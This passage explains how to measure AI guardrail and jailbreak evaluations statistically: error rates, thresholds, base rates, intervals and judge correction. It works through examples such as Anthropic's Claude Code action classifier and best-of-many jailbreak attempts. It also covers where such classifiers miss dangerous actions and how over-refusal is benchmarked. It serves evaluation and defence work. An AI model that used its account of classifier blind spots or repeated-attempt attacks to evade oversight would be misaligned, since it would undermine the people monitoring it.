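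2. Have at least two people label each case without seeing each other's labels or the verdict of any judge or guardrail. They should not have written the prompts or the policy. Some cases need experts, and for harms that target a group, some annotators should belong to that group.

3. If double labelling of every case is too expensive, draw a random sample and add a separate sample of suspected rare harms. Report the two separately, because mixing them changes kappa. With 90% observed and 70% expected agreement, the margin of error for kappa is about 0.36 either way with 30 cases and about 0.10 with 400.

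4. Publish the table of counts from before any discussion, like the one for ClawsBench above. From those four numbers, readers can calculate raw agreement, kappa and the agreement for each label themselves.

5. Let a third person examine each mismatch and record its cause. Slips need only a correction, and gaps in knowledge need an expert. If the rule was unclear, rewrite it and relabel every case that falls under it, including those on which the annotators agreed, since they may have agreed on a wrong reading.

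6. Keep the cases that remain in dispute, mark them, and give each a strict and a lenient label. Then report the guardrail's results on clear and disputed cases separately.

For example, a benchmark might have 900 clear cases and 100 disputed ones, with every disputed case labeled harmful under the strict standard and harmless under the lenient one. If a guardrail classifies 855 of the clear cases correctly and blocks 60 of the disputed ones, its accuracy on the clear cases is 95%. Its accuracy on all 1,000 cases is 91.5% under the strict labels and 89.5% under the lenient labels.

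## False negative and false positive rates

A guardrail that blocks everything has a false negative rate of zero, and one that blocks nothing has a false positive rate of zero, so neither rate alone is evidence that a guardrail works well.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a prototype that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Red-teamers attacked it for more than 3,000 hours, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Later versions refused far less, but these red-teamers did not attack them.

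*IndicGuard* (2026) reports that its model, built for Indian languages, refused none of the harmless prompts in XSTest but was right on only 58.57% of the unsafe prompts.

### How a threshold trades one error for the other

Many guardrails give each case a score and block it if the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless cases. *ConformalGuard* (2026) reports that a stricter threshold for a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4 cut false positives from 4.0% to 0.8% but lowered recall by 6.3 percentage points. Among 10,000 harmless cases and 100 harmful ones, that would mean 320 fewer false blocks and about six more misses.

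Developers can choose a threshold by limiting false positives first. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within three limits. One limit was a rise of at most 0.5 percentage points in the false positive rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

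Some guardrails leave little room to trade false positives against false negatives by changing the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a guardrail that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Its scores were almost exactly 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases, so no threshold could remove a few doubtful blocks without also removing most of the correct ones. When the researchers limited false positives to 1%, the guardrail kept only about a tenth of its recall.

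A threshold can also stop working as intended when the model that the guardrail protects is updated. Some guardrails, called probes, read that model's internal activity, so an update can change their scores. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) keeps the threshold fixed during such updates and counts a guardrail as damaged if its false positives at least double or fall by at least half. A fall usually means that the guardrail has started to miss more harmful content.

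### Comparing guardrails at the same false positive rate

Suppose guardrail A catches 92% of harmful prompts and blocks 6% of harmless ones, while guardrail B catches 85% and blocks 1%. These figures do not show which is better, because the developers may just have chosen different thresholds. If B catches 95% when its threshold is set to block 6% of harmless prompts, B is better at that false positive rate.

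*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) compared a classifier with several language models for a guardrail that screens plans for editing human genomes. The test used 100 safe stand-ins for toxins and 100 ordinary sequences. The classifier flagged 63 of the stand-ins at a threshold that allowed only one false positive. DeepSeek-v4-flash flagged 54, but it also wrongly flagged 12 of the ordinary sequences. At a threshold that also allowed 12 false positives, the classifier flagged all 100 stand-ins, which widened its lead from 9 to 46.

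Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, which is the chance that a random harmful case gets a higher score than a random harmless one. It covers all thresholds, including many that no product would use. Ali and colleagues trained one version of their classifier to ignore the overall mix of amino acids in a protein and compared it with a crude classifier that used only that mix. Their version had the higher AUROC, 0.985 against about 0.93, but at a false positive rate of about 1% it caught 53.9% of the hazards and the crude one caught 56.2%. Despite the gap in AUROC, there were too few data to show which was better at that false positive rate.

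A fair comparison also needs separate data for choosing the threshold. *Gate AI* (2026) compares its detector with competitors by adjusting its threshold until its false positive rate matches their published rate. It chooses some of these thresholds on the same cases it then scores, and acknowledges that this slightly inflates its results. Testers can avoid the problem by setting the threshold on half of the harmless cases and measuring both rates on cases they have not used.

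The harmless cases used to set the threshold must also resemble real use. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) sets thresholds both on 200 curated prompts and on prompts from real users, then measures the false positive rate on separate prompts of the same kind. A set of 200 is small for this purpose. If two prompts exceed the threshold, the measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could be from about 0.3% to 3.6%.

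A comparison of two guardrails set to the same refusal rate can still be inconclusive. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares an older and a newer Anthropic system, each set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat before red-teamers attacked it. The red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 queries to the newer one, which is about half as many per query. If the two systems were equally weak and the discoveries were independent, a split at least this favourable to the newer system would still occur about a quarter of the time.

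### An action checker for a coding agent

Claude Code is an agent that writes software and can run commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission before many actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a mode in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions and allows those it classifies as safe.

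Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The table adds a 95% interval for each result of the full system.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages | 95% interval for both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| 52 real dangerous actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% | 9% to 30% |
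| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged. It therefore removes false positives but cannot catch dangerous actions that the first stage missed, and it adds a false negative whenever it releases a dangerous action by mistake.

A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases corresponds to nine misses. The 95% interval is the range of true miss rates that fit this result reasonably well. The Wilson formula, a standard method that works for small samples, gives its two ends:

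(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate (9/52, or 0.173), n is the number of cases (52), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The resulting interval is 0.094 to 0.297, so the classifier may miss as few as about 9% of dangerous actions of this kind or as many as about 30%. Anthropic would need about 600 cases to narrow the margin to three percentage points either way.

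The first stage's 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of misses out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic does not explain the discrepancy. The figure could be an average over several runs, in which case the 17% may be one too.

The synthetic set gives a much narrower interval, but for a different kind of action, as it contains only attempts to send data to the wrong place. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which did not authorise it to overwrite the project's history. The two intervals do not overlap, so the gap between 17% and 5.7% is unlikely to be due to chance. Combining the two sets would give a miss rate of 6.3%, which would obscure the weaker result on real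 actions because the easier synthetic cases greatly outnumber them.

### What follows from a low base rate

The error rates do not show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous. That depends on the base rate, the share of harmful cases in the traffic. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that try to predict an agent's harmful actions, uses this formula:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

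π (pi) is the base rate, R is recall and F is the false positive rate. Anthropic has not published a base rate for Claude Code, so the table tries three. Each row covers 10,000 actions at the full system's error rates.

| Base rate | Dangerous actions | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | About 8 | About 2 | 40 | 17% |
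| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.8 on average | 0.2 on average | 40 | 2% |

If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, about five out of six blocks by the two-stage system would be mistakes, even though its false positive rate is only 0.4%. Out of 10,000 actions, the first stage alone would catch about nine of the ten dangerous ones, but it would also block about 850 harmless ones. With the second stage added, the system would miss about one more dangerous action but block about 810 fewer harmless ones.

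When harm is rare, reducing false positives improves precision much more than reducing misses. Halving the miss rate in the middle row would raise precision from 17% to only 19%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 29%. In a similar example from *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a defence that stops 90% of attacks and passes 99.9% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.4% at the same base rate. The paper recommends reporting precision for a range of base rates, because developers seldom know the true one.

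Low precision may be acceptable if a false block causes little disruption. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, it escalates to the user. In a long task with 500 checked actions, the chance of at least one false block would be about 87% if the errors were independent. If every false block ended the session, long tasks would rarely finish.

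The base rate also affects the reported false positive rate of 0.4%. Anthropic treats its 10,000 real actions as harmless and does not report whether anyone checked the blocked ones. If ten of the 10,000 were dangerous, about eight of the 40 blocks would be correct, and the true false positive rate would be about 0.3%.

Base rates also differ between types of harm. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by how often that category occurs in real conversations. A 1% failure rate in a common category may produce more failures than a 20% rate in a very rare one. This calculation doesn't account for severity, so a developer still has to treat a rare request about weapons as more serious than a common request for an insult.

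### Which dangerous actions could enter the test

Anthropic collected the 52 dangerous actions from its own employees' sessions. An action could be included if an employee refused permission for it or somebody flagged it afterwards. This is a reasonable way to find real cases, but it only finds actions that someone noticed were dangerous.

Several kinds of miss could therefore never appear among the 52:

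- **Approved and forgotten.** Users accept 93% of permission requests. If an employee approved a dangerous command without reading it and nothing visibly broke, nobody would have reported it.
- **Silent or delayed harm.** A deleted database attracts attention quickly, while a password copied to an outside server may not.
- **Situations outside Anthropic.** A hospital or a small shop has different systems, different data and perhaps less experienced users.

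The classifier may do worse on such cases than on the 52, because an action that looks dangerous to a busy employee probably contains clues that a classifier can also use. The set could also be biased the other way, if employees mainly refused borderline actions where the user's wishes were unclear. Nobody can tell from the 52 cases alone which bias is larger.

Anthropic also used this set during development, when it tuned the first stage to catch more of these actions and compared versions of the classifier. The version that does best on 52 cases does so partly by chance, so its miss rate on new cases of the same kind may be somewhat higher.

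Testers can estimate how many cases escaped notice if they have two independent ways of finding them. Suppose employees refused 30 dangerous actions and reviewers later flagged 30, with eight on both lists, for a total of 52 different actions. The reviewers found eight of the employees' 30, or 27%. If they also found 27% of all dangerous actions, there would be about 112 in total, and both groups would have missed about 60. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. The estimate would probably be too low here, because subtle actions are likely to escape both employees and reviewers.

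### Errors divided by the wrong number

Researchers sometimes divide false positives and false negatives by the total number of cases instead of by the number of harmless and harmful cases, respectively, which makes both rates look smaller.

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested how three models respond to harmful requests in English and Hausa. A fourth model judged whether each reply was unsafe, and human experts checked 270 of its verdicts. Said and Sani report that the judge agreed with the experts on 234 verdicts and missed 26 harmful replies. They give its precision as 94.4%, its false positive rate as 3.7% and its false negative rate as 9.6%.

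These numbers are enough to rebuild the full table. There were 36 mismatches, so if 26 were misses, the other ten were false positives. Ten is 3.7% of 270 and 26 is 9.6%, so both rates use all 270 replies as their denominator. A precision of 94.4% with ten false positives means the judge correctly flagged between 167 and 170 replies. Only 167 is consistent with the published kappa of 0.692.

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
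|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans: unsafe** | 167 | 26 | 193 |
| **Humans: safe** | 10 | 67 | 77 |
| **Total** | 177 | 93 | 270 |

The correct false positive rate is 10 of 77, or 13.0%, and the correct false negative rate is 26 of 193, or 13.5%. Said and Sani conclude that the judge is "rarely too strict", but it wrongly flagged about one in eight safe replies. With only 77 safe replies, the 95% interval for that rate is about 7% to 22%. They also conclude that the judge understates how often attacks succeed, which still holds for this sample because there were more false negatives than false positives.

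The paper presents the kappa as agreement between the two human experts, but it probably measures agreement between the humans and the judge. It matches the kappa calculated from the rebuilt human-judge table to three decimal places.

Readers can detect this mistake without rebuilding a table by adding the agreement rate to the two error rates. When both error rates have the correct denominators and the test includes both kinds of case, the sum is above 100% unless the system makes no errors. In this study, agreement is 86.7%, and the three rates add up to exactly 100%.

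*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of refusals by language models, may contain a similar error. It reports that Llama-3-8B refused 4.22% of XSTest's safe prompts and that Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.44%. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, and neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of them. The percentages match 19 and 2 out of all 450 XSTest prompts. If 19 and 2 are the numbers of safe prompts refused, the correct rates are 7.6% and 0.8%.

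Software can also miscalculate these rates. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) re-examines results for guardrails that compare texts by similarity, including one with a reported false positive rate of 50%. The code had estimated that rate by linear interpolation between the rates at two other thresholds. A direct count found 23 false positives in 1,500 cases, or 1.5%. Direct counting changed the false positive rate for 19 of the 21 configurations, so researchers should count errors at the threshold the guardrail uses.

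Wrong labels are harder to correct, because they put cases in the wrong row of the table. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) re-examined 1,420 apparent failures of its guardrail and attributed 77% of the false negatives, but only 3% of the false positives, to wrong benchmark labels. Reviewing only apparent failures can raise the score but never lower it, because it leaves out cases where both the guardrail and the label were wrong. A fair review would also include a random sample of the apparent successes.

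### When a test finds no failures

A guardrail that catches all 100 harmful prompts in a test has a measured miss rate of zero, but its true miss rate may be higher. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of catching all n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. For 100 cases, this approximation gives 3% and the exact calculation gives 2.95%. Showing that a miss rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 harmful cases without a miss, and showing that a false positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless cases without a false block. Even if Anthropic's classifier had caught all 52 dangerous actions, its true miss rate could have been as high as 5.6%.

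Two common methods give misleading intervals when a test records no errors. The simplest textbook interval extends 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of the observed error rate p, where n is the number of cases, so it has no width when p is zero. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the test results and measures how much the rate varies. If every result is a success, each new sample contains only successes, so this interval has no width either. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the textbook method for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. For one miss in 52 cases, that method gives a range that starts below zero.

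### Repeated runs and variants

The 3/n bound requires independent cases. In *BioFirewall*, the guardrail refused none of 288 legitimate genome-editing plans, which gives an upper bound of 1.03% on its rate of wrongful refusals. But 280 of these plans came from one template and differed only in the name of a gene, and the other eight came from two more templates. Ali and colleagues therefore also report the bound for three independent cases, which is 63.2%, and claim no guarantee for real use. The 1.03% bound applies only to changes in the gene's name, and the test reveals little about other kinds of plan, as the 63.2% bound shows.

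Running the same scenario again adds even less variety. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions an outside test of the same action checker in which none of 720 attacks succeeded, but these were ten runs each of 72 scenarios. The upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.4% if all 720 attacks were independent, but it is about 4% if each scenario counts only once.

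The repeated runs are still useful because they can reveal an attack that works only one time in ten. The right bound for new scenarios lies between the two figures and depends on how strongly results from the same scenario are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the 720 runs would be worth about 131 independent ones, and the bound would be about 2.3%. The correlation cannot be estimated from the results when every attack fails, so the cautious choice is to count scenarios rather than runs.

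When a test does find failures, researchers can allow for related cases by calculating a clustered standard error. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents break European Union law, expanded 60 original requests into 600 and ran each one ten times. It first averages the ten runs, so each request has one score. It then applies this formula:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

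SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of requests (600), sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different requests, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers all pairs of requests that come from the same original. If these requests tend to score high or low together, most of the products in the sum are positive and the margin of error grows. If their scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out. Leaving out this step makes the margin too small, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, makes the same point about repeated runs.

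*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that evaluations often draw on only two to ten sources, and that clustered standard errors tend to be too small with so few groups.

### Where the harmless cases come from

A guardrail's false positive rate depends on which harmless requests a benchmark includes, just as its false negative rate depends on which harmful ones it includes. A sample of ordinary traffic shows how often the guardrail will wrongly block users' requests. But most ordinary requests don't resemble harmful ones, so a guardrail can have a low false positive rate on that sample and still block harmless questions from nearly every chemistry student.

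Some benchmarks test for false positives directly, using harmless prompts that look dangerous. XSTest has 250 such prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. *OR-Bench* (2024) includes a separate set of toxic prompts to identify models that refuse less of everything, including harmful requests. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that XSTest may be getting easier for the best models. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces a newer set, XSB, which has 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts and marks the words in each that might trigger a refusal. It also introduces MS-XSB, which places such requests in longer conversations.

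False positive rates can differ widely between ordinary harmless prompts and harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones or concern a guardrail's subject. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two existing defences that caused refusals on fewer than 1% of ordinary questions about science, mathematics and programming. On XSTest, the unprotected model refused 12.22% of the safe prompts, and the two defences raised this by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers against chemical weapons increased refusals on Claude.ai traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but false positives increased more noticeably on chemistry-related questions.

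Two test sets with the same purpose can give different results. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports that several models refused far more on XSTest than on OR-Bench, probably because the models reacted to single words. A score on one difficult set is therefore weak evidence of how a model will score on another, and it can't be used to calculate precision in a product. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends using rates from ordinary traffic for that calculation.

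Anthropic's papers on its Constitutional Classifiers are unusual in giving refusal rates on real traffic.

| System | Refusals | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype (2025) | About 44% | Claude.ai traffic |
| Improved version (2025) | About 1.74% | Claude.ai traffic |
| Version for chemical weapons only (2025) | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
| Older design (2026 paper) | 0.073% | Production queries |
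| Newer single classifier (2026) | 0.038% | Production queries |
| Two-stage classifier (2026) | 0.036% | Production queries |
| Final system (2026) | 0.050% | Production queries |

The final system's refusal rate was 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% listed for the older design in Cunningham and colleagues' table. They contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a fall of almost 90%. Two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one, whose main advantages are lower cost and a lower rate of serious weaknesses found by red-teamers.

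The units may also differ, since the 2025 figure is a share of conversations and the 2026 figure is a share of queries. If each conversation had eight queries and each query had an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, about 0.4% of conversations would contain a refusal, which would be no improvement on the 2025 figure.

These rates count every refusal, including correct ones. This makes little difference when a system refuses 44% of traffic. At 0.05%, the system refuses only five queries in 10,000, and if one of the five is a real request for help with a weapon, the false positive rate is about 0.04%. Someone has to read a sample of the refused queries to estimate how many were refused correctly.

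The older design and the newer single classifier were both set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but one refused almost twice as much production traffic as the other. Two guardrails with the same refusal rate on one source of harmless cases can therefore have different rates on another.

### Missing verdicts

A guardrail built on a language model sometimes gives no usable verdict because it refuses to answer, replies in the wrong format or fails for technical reasons. How testers count these cases can affect the result more than the guardrail's real ability does.

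In the *BioFirewall* tests, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a verdict on 29 of the 100 stand-ins for toxins and 82 of the 100 ordinary sequences. It flagged 11 of the 29 and none of the 82. The error rates depend on how the missing verdicts are counted. If they are excluded, the false negative rate is 62% and the false positive rate is 0%. If they count as not flagged, the rates are 89% and 0%. If they count as flagged, both rates are 18%.

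| Treatment of missing verdicts | Hazards caught | Harmless sequences blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 38% | 0% |
| Count them as "allow" | 11% | 0% |
| Count them as "block" | 82% | 18% |

Leaving out missing verdicts is the least useful choice, because verdicts were missing far more often for hazardous sequences. The right choice between the other two depends on what the product does when a verdict is missing. A missing verdict is a false negative if the product lets a harmful request through, and a false positive if it blocks a harmless one. Ali and colleagues list refusals, missing calls, technical failures and scored answers separately, so readers can apply the rule that fits their system.

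### The minimum a report should state

1. **Counts.** Give the number of harmful and harmless cases that the guardrail blocked and allowed. Readers can then calculate any rate themselves and find mistakes like the one in Said and Sani's study.

2. **Denominators.** State what each rate is a share of, and whether the unit is a query, a conversation or an action. If some actions skip the guardrail, state whether the total includes them. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the manual for Claude Code, separates actions that the classifier reviews from those that skip it, but the test results do not make clear which kinds are among the 10,000.

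3. **Threshold.** Report the threshold, the data used to choose it and the false positive rate it was meant to achieve. Check that rate again after every change to the guardrail or the model behind it.

4. **Source of cases.** Explain how people found or wrote the cases, who decided that they were harmful or harmless, and whether developers used them for tuning. Report ordinary traffic and deliberately difficult cases separately.

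5. **Intervals.** Give a 95% interval for each rate and the number of independent scenarios behind it. If there were no failures, give the upper bound.

6. **Missing verdicts.** Count them separately for harmful and harmless cases, and state what the product does when one occurs.

A result for harmful prompts could read: "We wrote 400 prompts, four from each of 100 separate ideas, and used none of them for tuning. At a threshold set for 0.5% false positives on ordinary traffic, the guardrail blocked 352, allowed 40 and gave no verdict on 8. Our product allows requests without a verdict, so the miss rate is 48 of 400, or 12%." The confidence interval should account for similar outcomes among prompts from the same idea. If all four always had the same outcome, the 95% interval would be about 7% to 20%, compared with about 9% to 16% for 400 independent prompts.

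## Attack success rates and the judges behind them

Two laboratories can attack the same model and correctly calculate very different attack success rates because they allow different numbers of attempts or use different judges.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate, much as a poll of voters estimates the opinion of an electorate. Testers define what they are estimating by choosing a success criterion, a distribution of goals and the conditions of attack.

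The success criterion is the rule for which outputs count as harmful. It is separate from the judge, which applies the rule and may make mistakes. The distribution of goals is the range of harmful requests that the test's goals represent, such as all the requests for help with fraud that a bank's chatbot receives. The conditions include what the attacker knows about the model, how many attempts the attacker gets and the model's settings.

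Two attack success rates can show which system is safer only if they measure comparable quantities and each rate validly measures its own quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a parallel with medicine. If researchers compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, the new drug could look better just because fewer people die in two years than in three, no matter how many patients were in the study.

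Comparisons between kinds of harm often fail this test because the goals in one category may be harder to achieve than those in another. Such a comparison would make sense if both sets of goals were sampled from real requests, because the difference would then reflect how the model fails in use.

Reusing goals causes a similar problem. Suppose a tester tries 50 attack prompts on the same 100 goals, and each prompt has a true success rate of 10%. By luck alone, the best of the 50 will probably score around 17%. To estimate how well that prompt works in general, the tester has to test it on new goals.

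### Counting attempts

Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their attack method succeeded on 89% of goals against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an established method. But the established method produced one reply per goal, while theirs produced 392 (eight under each of 49 settings). A program picked the most promising of the 392, and the judge scored that one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that scoring only that reply gave nearly the same result as counting a goal as achieved if any of the replies passed the judge.

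If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

A method that works only 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%, chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The figures of 89% and 31% therefore do not show which method is better. The competing method's search produced 500 candidate prompts for each goal, but Huang and colleagues used only the last one. A fairer test could have given that method 392 attempts too.

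Two models with the same success rate per attempt can also score differently under some counting rules. In the invented example below, each of 100 goals gets ten attempts. Against model A, 10 goals succeed on every attempt and the other 90 never succeed. Against model B, every goal succeeds 10% of the time.

| Counting rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all attempts that succeed | 10% | 10% |
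| Share of goals with at least one success | 10% | 65% |
| Share of goals where all ten attempts succeed | 10% | Almost 0% |

The middle rule suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the last rule, which measures how reliably an attack works. Both rules are legitimate, but a reader who sees only "attack success rate" cannot tell which the testers used.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they increased the randomness of Llama 2 13B Chat's replies. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest settings. But the successes spread over more prompts, so the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 replies rose.

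They also tested repetition without any attack by sending the 160 prompts of Chu and colleagues 50 times each to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model, at a high level of randomness. The judge counted at least one success for 83% of the prompts. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for the same model with one reply per prompt, and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, and many of the prompts are arguably harmless, so the 83% does not mean that the model gave dangerous help that often. But most of the 17 methods scored below 60% on this model, so they may have added little to plain repetition. A study that allows an attack 50 attempts should also try the unaltered prompt 50 times.

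Changing the limit on attempts can reverse the ranking of two jailbreak methods. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two methods on 50 goals against Vicuna, a small open model. The first method, with one attempt per goal, succeeded on 32%, and the second, with up to 25 attempts, succeeded on 64%. When both were allowed up to five attempts, the first succeeded on 66% and the second on 16%. The number of attempts does not explain the whole reversal, because the researchers also cut the second method from five separate searches to one. They ran each version only once.

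With enough attempts, almost any system will fail at least once. NIST helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models, an average of about 19,000 per model. If each attempt independently had a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, a model would still have an 85% chance of failing at least once. Counting the models that failed at least once would therefore be a poor way to identify the most resistant one.

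NIST advises that testing attacks on agents over several attempts may give more realistic results than testing each attack once. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the number of attempts, so readers can pick the point that fits their product. If a service suspends accounts after ten blocked requests, the rate after ten attempts is more useful than the rate after 392, unless attackers can easily open new accounts.

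### How a judge's errors change the rate

The calculations so far assume that the judge is always right. Judges make two kinds of error, and Chouldechova and colleagues show how these change the reported rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly successful attacks that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If α (alpha) is the true success rate for single attempts, the expected reported rate r is:

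r = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The first term covers the real successes that the judge labels correctly, and the second covers the failures that it labels as successes. In the example below, two systems each face 100 attacks, and 50 succeed against each system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Real successes counted | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
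| Failures counted as successes | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The systems are equally safe and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet B looks 14 percentage points worse. A study that reported only the judge's accuracy would give readers no reason to doubt the difference.

False positives matter most when attacks rarely work. If only 1% of attacks succeeded against each system, the same judge would give success rates of about 17% for A and 31% for B, and nearly all of those successes would be false positives.

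In practice, judges' errors differ between systems. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that both of their judges often mistook a certain kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for harmful compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In another of their comparisons, a rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT reversed the order, with 64% and 36%.

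The choice of judge can also change which attack looks strongest. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attack methods against three small open models and scored the replies with three judges. The first counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the second was a trained classifier, and the third was a language model that rated how specific and convincing the answer was. A translation-based method succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to the phrase check, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to the language model.

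The phrase check was clearly wrong about many of these cases. For one of the models, the researchers read the 50 replies that a scoring program had selected, and 31 of them only translated the request back into English. But the classifier wasn't always more lenient than the language model. For another attack, the success rate was 0% according to the classifier and 37.3% according to the language model. Researchers therefore can't correct for a judge by assuming it is always strict or always lenient.

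More attempts also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would report success on 39.5% of goals after 50 failed attempts at each, if its errors were independent. After 100 failed attempts, the figure would be 63%.

This possibility complicates another of their experiments. They sent each of 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times, at an ordinary level of randomness. The success rate had been 0% under all three judges with a single reply per request, but it rose to 100%, 80% and 50% with 100 replies. One of the researchers read the replies and put the true figure at about 42%. That reading was informal and had no written criterion, but it suggests that most of the successes in the lowest figure were real, and that a model may answer a request on a later try after refusing it once.

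### Correcting the rate

If testers know a judge's error rates, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true success rate:

r − FPR = (TPR − FPR) × α

α = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, and for system B it gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60. Both equal 0.5, the true rate. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges. Testers first estimate the two error rates from a calibration set, which is a sample of outputs labelled by both people and the judge.

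*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments made a similar point. On a small calibration set of 164 pairs with known answers, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 others. The researchers used these figures to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. For example, if the model had labelled 10% of a large set as similar, the corrected figure would be about 8%. The method assumes that the model's error rates are the same across all the pairs.

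The correction becomes unstable when the true and false positive rates are close together, because it divides by the difference between them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes a judge that does better than guessing, meaning one with a positive difference. An error of one percentage point in the reported rate changes the corrected rate by 1.25 points if the difference is 0.8, and by 10 points if it is 0.1. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that the variance of the estimate grows with the inverse square of the difference. A judge with a difference of 0.1 would therefore need roughly 64 times as much data as one with a difference of 0.8 for equal precision.

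Even a good judge can leave a low success rate uncertain. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 5 of 50 failed attacks in the calibration set, a false positive rate of 10%. If its labels give a success rate of 12%, correcting for both kinds of error lowers it to 2.5%. But 5 in 50 is compatible with a true false positive rate anywhere from about 4% to 21%. The corrected success rate would be about 9% at the lower end of that range and negative, which is impossible, at the upper end. The testers would need many more labelled failures to tell whether attacks succeed often or hardly ever.

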